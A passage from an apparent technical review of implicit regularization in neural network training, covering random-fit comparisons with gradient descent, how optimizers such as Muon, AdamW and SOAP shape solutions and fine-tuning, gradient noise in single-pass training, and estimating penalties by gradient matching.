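The number of training examples per parameter fits the earlier studies' results somewhat better than dataset size alone. Yang and colleagues found a clear advantage for high-volume solutions with only 40 training points, while Pakman and colleagues used 600 and still found a disadvantage for random fits. The ratio of examples to parameters was about 0.7 in Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment but at most 0.008 in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, and below 0.0003 in the network of width 1,000 where high-volume solutions lost their advantage. Peleg and Hein also found that gradient descent's advantage grew as they widened the networks, which lowers the ratio. But the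 studies also differed in their tasks, their weights and whether they used training loss or training accuracy, so the ratio is only one possible explanation.

Theory leads us to expect that random sampling needs a fair amount of data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the earlier guarantees for Guess and Check to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d can produce the outputs closely enough, then a random fit by a network of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about

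w·d·W·D / n,

up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the numerator is 5,000. With 32 examples the bound is far above 1, so poor results at that size don't contradict it. The bound also gets worse with W, so it is compatible with the theorem that Guess and Check fails for very wide factorizations.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the random fit must reproduce. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, then with enough data and depth the error rate is at most of order W·ε, where W is the network's width. For a network of width 100, this bound is informative only if well under 1% of the labels are wrong.

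It is uncertain how far the experiment applies to ordinary networks. Pakman and colleagues chose binary weights to make the counting possible, but gradient descent can't train such weights directly. They used BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight, computes the output from only the copy's sign, and updates the copy. They used Adam for the updates. The gap is therefore between random binary networks and networks trained with this whole procedure, and ordinary gradient descent on continuous weights could be biased toward different solutions.

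### The prior, and a more decisive test

Every comparison with random sampling also depends on the prior. In the example x1 + 2·x2 = 5, equal Gaussian priors for the two parameters give fits centered on (1, 2), but if the standard deviation of x1 is 10 and that of x2 is 1, the center moves to about (4.81, 0.10). The model, the data and the set of minima are the same, but a typical fit now predicts about 4.81 instead of 1 on the input (1, 0). Peleg and Hein found that rescaling the weights didn't affect Guess and Check in their ReLU networks, but this doesn't cover other changes to the prior. So random sampling may fail because of the prior rather than the architecture, and its successes are also partly due to the prior.

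A more decisive experiment would use one family of ordinary continuous-weight networks and vary the width and the number of examples separately, from tens of examples to at least several thousand. It would draw random fits from the distribution that initializes gradient descent and compare them with gradient descent's solution twice, first when it fits the data and again after further training has increased the margins. The first comparison would show whether the optimizer is biased toward certain solutions in reaching a fit, and the second would add the effect of continued training. Matching the random fits to each stage by margin as well as training accuracy would test whether margins explain the difference between Yang and colleagues' results and Peleg and Hein's.

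The same experiment could check the sampler by starting it both from random fits and from gradient descent's solutions. If the sampler works properly, both starts should lead to the same distribution of test accuracy. The volume hypothesis predicts that, at every width, gradient descent's error rate approaches that of typical random fits as the amount of data grows. If random fits still make about twice as many errors as gradient descent's solutions with thousands of examples, as they did with 600 MNIST images, the optimizer accounts for a substantial part of the selection.

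## Does the idea apply to training that never reaches a minimum?

The comparisons of optimizer and architecture used networks that fit their training examples. Large language models rarely fit theirs. They see most of their text once or a few times, and training stops with the loss well above its minimum. Such a run never reaches the set of minima, so an auxiliary problem defined over that set can't describe where the run ends.

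### Selection among models with the same loss

When training never reaches a minimum, implicit regularization can still mean a preference among parameter settings with equal loss, because many settings share any given loss. In the running example, the loss is ½ everywhere on the line x1 + 2·x2 = 4. Gradient flow from the origin crosses this line at (0.8, 1.6) on its way to (1, 2), while coordinate descent with tiny steps crosses it at (0, 2). If we stop both runs there, their outputs on the new input (1, 0) are 0.8 and 0.

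Stopping early can leave two training methods with different solutions when full training would bring them to the same one. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient flow with an idealized Muon on a product of two matrices. Gradient flow from a tiny initialization again learns the target's largest singular values first, whereas Muon raises them all at the same rate and so finishes the smallest first. Suppose the target has singular values 4 and 1, and the loss is half the sum of their squared errors. When the loss reaches ½, gradient flow has learned about 4 and 0, while Muon has learned 3 and 1. Gradient flow's matrix is then nearly rank one and Muon's is rank two, although both reach the target if training continues.

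When training makes a single pass over the data, every batch is new, so its loss measures performance on new data and the usual gap between training and test loss disappears. We still need to explain which model training selects, because two models with the same average loss can make different mistakes, and further training can affect them differently.

### Gradient noise when every batch is new

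When training repeats data, small batches often produce better models, perhaps because their gradients are noisier. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether this noise still helps in a single pass through the data. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and GPT-2-small on C4, a collection of web text. They also trained a ConvNext-T image classifier on ImageNet, using ten passes with randomly altered images to approximate a single pass. For comparison, they trained the same models for repeated passes over small subsets, such as 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens (pieces of text). They compared runs after equal numbers of steps, without accounting for the smaller amount of compute that each small-batch step uses.

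On the repeated subsets, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but then their loss leveled off and small batches eventually did better. In the single-pass runs, larger batches had the lower loss after any given number of steps.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether noise had permanently pushed the small-batch runs into a worse region or had only scattered them around the path of noiseless gradient descent. They raised the batch size of a GPT-2 run from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost exactly the curve of a run that had used large batches throughout, shifted to later steps. They call the shared route the "golden path".

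They also prove that noise acts this way on a quadratic loss. For a direction of curvature s and gradient errors ξ(k) with mean zero, the deviation d from the noiseless run obeys

d(k+1) = (1 − ηs)·d(k) − η·ξ(k).

The average deviation is zero, and once the noise stops, the deviation is multiplied by 1 − ηs at each step. With ηs = 0.1, it falls to 12% of its size in 20 steps. Neural networks may behave differently, because label noise can slowly move their parameters along a set of minima. This drift matters most once the loss gradient is close to zero, which may be why there is no sign of it in a single pass over the data.

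Two models with similar loss curves could still compute different functions, so Vyas and colleagues compared predictions too. They measured the distance between two models as half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, averaged over test inputs. After a noisy run switched to large batches, its model was about as far from a large-batch model with the same loss as two large-batch models with different random starts were from each other.

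This is good evidence that batch size doesn't change the kind of function learned on these tasks. But an average over typical inputs could miss differences on rare ones, and the experiments did not compare optimizers. Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay can still improve single-pass training, in which no data is repeated.

In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training runs on small synthetic tasks and found that the effect of the learning rate (the step size) largely disappeared at equal training loss. The strength of Adam's rescaling still mattered. They varied it by replacing the square root in Adam's denominator with a power p, where p = 0 gives no rescaling and p = ½ gives Adam. For two parameters with mean squared gradients of 1 and 0.01, raising p from 0 to ½ makes the second parameter's step ten times larger relative to the first.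 These ratios still differed between values of p at equal loss, but this is weak evidence that the models differed, because p sets the ratios directly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, p also changed which images remained hard to fit.

### Do optimizers differ in more than speed?

Most comparisons of optimizers for language models measure the loss after a fixed amount of training. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports validation losses of 2.847 for AdamW, 2.806 for Muon and 2.791 for SOAP at 760 million parameters. SOAP rescales gradients as AdamW does, but in rotated coordinates that it estimates from past gradients. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), SOAP becomes exactly AdamW if the rotation leaves the coordinates unchanged.

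These gaps could simply mean that some optimizers are faster, and how much faster is uncertain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists reported speedups of 1.1 to 2 times for Muon over AdamW. It traces some of the larger ones to poorly chosen learning rates for AdamW or to runs that ended before the learning rate had fully decayed.

The best evidence that the optimizer and its settings affect only the speed of training comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They plotted the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on one collection of text against their loss on another, or on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Checkpoints from one training setup fall on a curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing the optimizer, learning rate, schedule or weight decay had little or no effect. Even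 replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved it. Two models with the same data and similar training losses should therefore do about equally well on the benchmarks.

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) finds a similar pattern across seven optimizers. The best learning rate scaled differently with the amount of data depending on the optimizer, but the tuned loss always fell roughly as the inverse cube root of that amount, so halving the loss takes about eight times as much data. However, models whose losses fall at the same rate can still differ, including in ways that average loss doesn't measure.

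Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the optimizer also determines which of the network's representable functions training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues propose designing optimizers to produce particular properties, even if training is slower.

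Their first example concerns forgetting. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo, which estimates how a change to one weight affects the gradients of others, forgot less than networks trained from the same starting weights with AdamW or stochastic gradient descent. Their internal representations also had a lower effective rank. In a second test, they trained a network on two digits at a time. With Shampoo, the final network retained some accuracy on earlier pairs. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate.

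The second example is an optimizer that favors sparse solutions by multiplying each weight's gradient by |x|^β, where x is the weight and β > 0. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small. An existing method gets this effect from the parametrization, by writing x = w^α for positive weights. By the chain rule, gradient flow on w then gives

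dx/dt = −α²·x^(2 − 2/α)·∂L/∂x,

so with infinitesimal steps the two methods agree for β = 2 − 2/α, apart from a constant factor in speed. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge the resulting objection that a change of parametrization could do the same job as a new optimizer. They reply that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model often can't change its architecture but can choose the optimizer.

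These examples show that optimizers can matter, but the networks were small, and the Shampoo comparison did not match training losses. Dragutinović and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each source has its own layer, and all of them share one 64×64 layer. The task is the same for every pair of input and output sources, but training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs. Stochastic gradient descent and idealized Muon both fit the training pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent was also correct on the other 35. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the task, while Muon's had a much higher effective rank.

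Muon's disadvantage depends on the data. In another experiment, a single pixel in each MNIST image also revealed the digit. Stochastic gradient descent relied less on the pixel than Muon did when it was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. The results on rank are hard to combine. Without its running averages, Shampoo makes the same update as idealized Muon, yet Pascanu and colleagues found a lower effective rank with Shampoo. They measured representations rather than weights and used different tasks, so neither result establishes a general preference for high or low rank.

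Two studies closer to practice compare optimizers at nearly equal loss. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), AdamW and Muon followed almost identical loss curves when each used its best learning rate, but the curvature at Muon's solution was lower by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. Curvature did not predict how judges rated the models' answers. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, which are mostly noise, optimizers learned different functions with statistically indistinguishable test losses.

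### Differences that appear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal differences that the pretraining loss doesn't show. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that a model pretrained with Adam did worse when they fine-tuned it with Muon instead of Adam. The gap shrank when they used LoRA, which restricts the updates by training only a low-rank change to each weight matrix. They attribute the mismatch to the two optimizers' different implicit regularization.

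The largest controlled comparison is by Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained language models with 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, using AdamW or Muon, and fine-tuned them on four datasets. This took nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured each model's loss on the new task and its loss on the original kind of text, which rises as the model forgets.

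Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. With little pretraining data, its models also did better after fine-tuning. Beyond a certain amount, AdamW's models learned the new task better and forgot less. On a dataset of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. These ratios correspond to about 9.6 billion and 6 billion total tokens, so the ratio fell mostly because the models were larger.

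This partly reconciles the result with *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that Muon's features transfer better. Li and colleagues say the earlier finding matches their own results with small amounts of data.

The reversal doesn't yet prove that the optimizers select different models at equal loss. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. If Muon only gets further than AdamW along the same path with the same data, its models could have a lower loss and also be harder to fine-tune. A direct test would train AdamW for longer, until it matches Muon's pretraining loss, and then fine-tune both models.

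Their theory gives some reason to expect a difference beyond speed. They take the average gap between a model's score for the right answer and its scores for the wrong ones, and divide it by the spread of the wrong answers' scores. A larger ratio makes the right answer more robust to random changes in the scores. They compare one step of gradient descent with one step of idealized Muon in a linear model that memorizes random pairs of vectors. With enough pairs per dimension, gradient descent has the larger ratio, by a factor that approaches 3π/8, or about 1.18. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a longer step can't produce this advantage. In the language models, the ratio was also higher for Muon with little data and for AdamW with a lot.

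The learning rate can have a similar hidden effect. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay reduced forgetting after fine-tuning, although they did not always lower the pretraining loss. In a model with about a billion parameters, a short phase of training explicitly aimed at low sharpness reduced forgetting on three fine-tuning datasets but not on a fourth, about music.

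### Estimating a penalty from a training run

If training stops before a minimum, the leftover gradient may contain information about what it prefers. Rudoler and colleagues use this in a method called *gradient matching*. They assume that the trained parameters x̂ minimize the loss plus an unknown penalty R, so the two gradients must cancel:

∇L(x̂) + ∇R(x̂) = 0.

They then choose a family of penalties and find the member that comes closest to satisfying this equation. In the running example, one step of size 0.1 from the origin leads to (0.5, 1), where −∇L is (2.5, 5). The ridge penalty (λ/2)‖x‖² has gradient λ·(0.5, 1) there, so λ = 5 cancels the loss gradient exactly. This is the early-stopping penalty we calculated earlier. When no λ matches every entry, the method minimizes the squared mismatch. A score of 1 means the penalty cancels the whole gradient, and 0 means it is no better than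 no penalty.

Rudoler and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover penalties they had added. They trained ReLU networks with 36 combinations of ℓ1 and squared Euclidean penalties, on ten datasets each. The estimates were accurate for penalties of moderate strength. Very weak penalties left too little signal. Strong ones pushed many weights so close to zero that the method could not tell the two penalties apart, because it smooths the ℓ1 norm there.

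They also applied the method to early stopping in a linear regression with 10 variables and 1,000 examples. The theoretical penalty is a symmetric 10×10 matrix with 55 free entries, but one run gives only 10 equations. They recovered the full matrix from ten runs with the same inputs but different outputs, all stopped after 500 steps. Resampling a single dataset worked less well, and when the outputs had little noise, the estimate was worse than a matrix of zeros.

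Measuring the finite-step penalty required a different version of the method, because the squared gradient describes the training path rather than its endpoint. At several points in training, the researchers compared one gradient descent step with an accurate simulation of gradient flow over the same time. They attributed the difference to the penalty and recovered its predicted coefficient, η/4, in networks trained on MNIST. A Taylor expansion guarantees this coefficient for small steps, so the experiment mainly tests the method rather than the theory.

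### Dropout is more than a ridge penalty

*Dropout* randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. In a linear model, we can work out its average effect exactly. Suppose we drop each input entry with probability p and divide the remaining entries by 1 − p, which keeps the average input unchanged. For one example with input a, the average loss is then the ordinary squared loss plus

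½·(p/(1 − p))·Σ ai²·xi².

So dropout penalizes a weight more if its input is large. In the running example with p = ½, the penalty is ½(x1² + 4·x2²), and the minimum moves to (1.67, 0.83). If we explain this point with an ordinary ridge penalty, gradient matching gives λ = 1.6 and a score of 0.64. But training with that penalty leads to (0.76, 1.52), which is quite different.

Rudoler and colleagues found a larger mismatch in neural networks. They trained 480 classifiers on MNIST with various widths, depths and dropout rates, and fitted a ridge penalty to each. The scores were low. For ten networks with a dropout rate of 0.3, they then restarted from the same initial weights and trained without dropout, with or without the fitted penalty:

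| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| Fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |
| Neither | 97.86% |

The ridge networks were less accurate than the matching dropout networks in all ten cases, and typically disagreed with them on about 1.7% of test images. The fitted coefficients were only around 10⁻⁹, so the penalty unsurprisingly changed almost nothing. After thousands of epochs, all the networks classified every training image correctly, which probably left little loss gradient for a penalty to cancel. If dropout shaped the network earlier in training, the gradient at the end might not reflect it.

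### Why a good match proves little

A high score doesn't show that a regularizer is at work either, because some penalty always matches perfectly. At (0.5, 1) in the running example, the linear penalty 2.5·x1 + 5·x2 cancels the gradient as well as the ridge penalty does. We built this linear penalty from the endpoint, so it is another version of Belabbas's trivial problem. It also doesn't single out that endpoint, since the loss plus this penalty has the same value all along the line x1 + 2·x2 = 2.5.

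Different penalties can also reproduce the same model. In the 10-variable regression, Rudoler and colleagues fitted a diagonal matrix to a single run. It differed from the theoretical matrix, but training with it gave exactly the same weights as early stopping. So we can't tell from agreement on one dataset which penalty would predict the result on another.

Large language models pose another problem, because a leftover gradient may only mean that training is unfinished. In the running example, the estimated λ shrinks toward zero as training continues. Rudoler and colleagues therefore recommend removing the suspected cause, retraining with the fitted penalty, and comparing the models. This is expensive for a large language model, and the published weights alone don't include the training data or the optimizer's internal state.

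AdamW and Muon add a further difficulty because they rescale the gradient. Gradient matching fits a penalty whose gradient accounts for the difference between the actual update and a plain gradient step along a training path. With rescaling, that difference is generally not the gradient of any function. Suppose an optimizer for the running example updates only x2. The penalty's gradient would then have to be (5 − x1 − 2·x2, 0). The second entry means that the penalty doesn't depend on x2, but the first means that its slope in x1 depends on x2. No penalty can satisfy both conditions, so a fitted one can only approximate the optimizer's effect, even in a model with two parameters.
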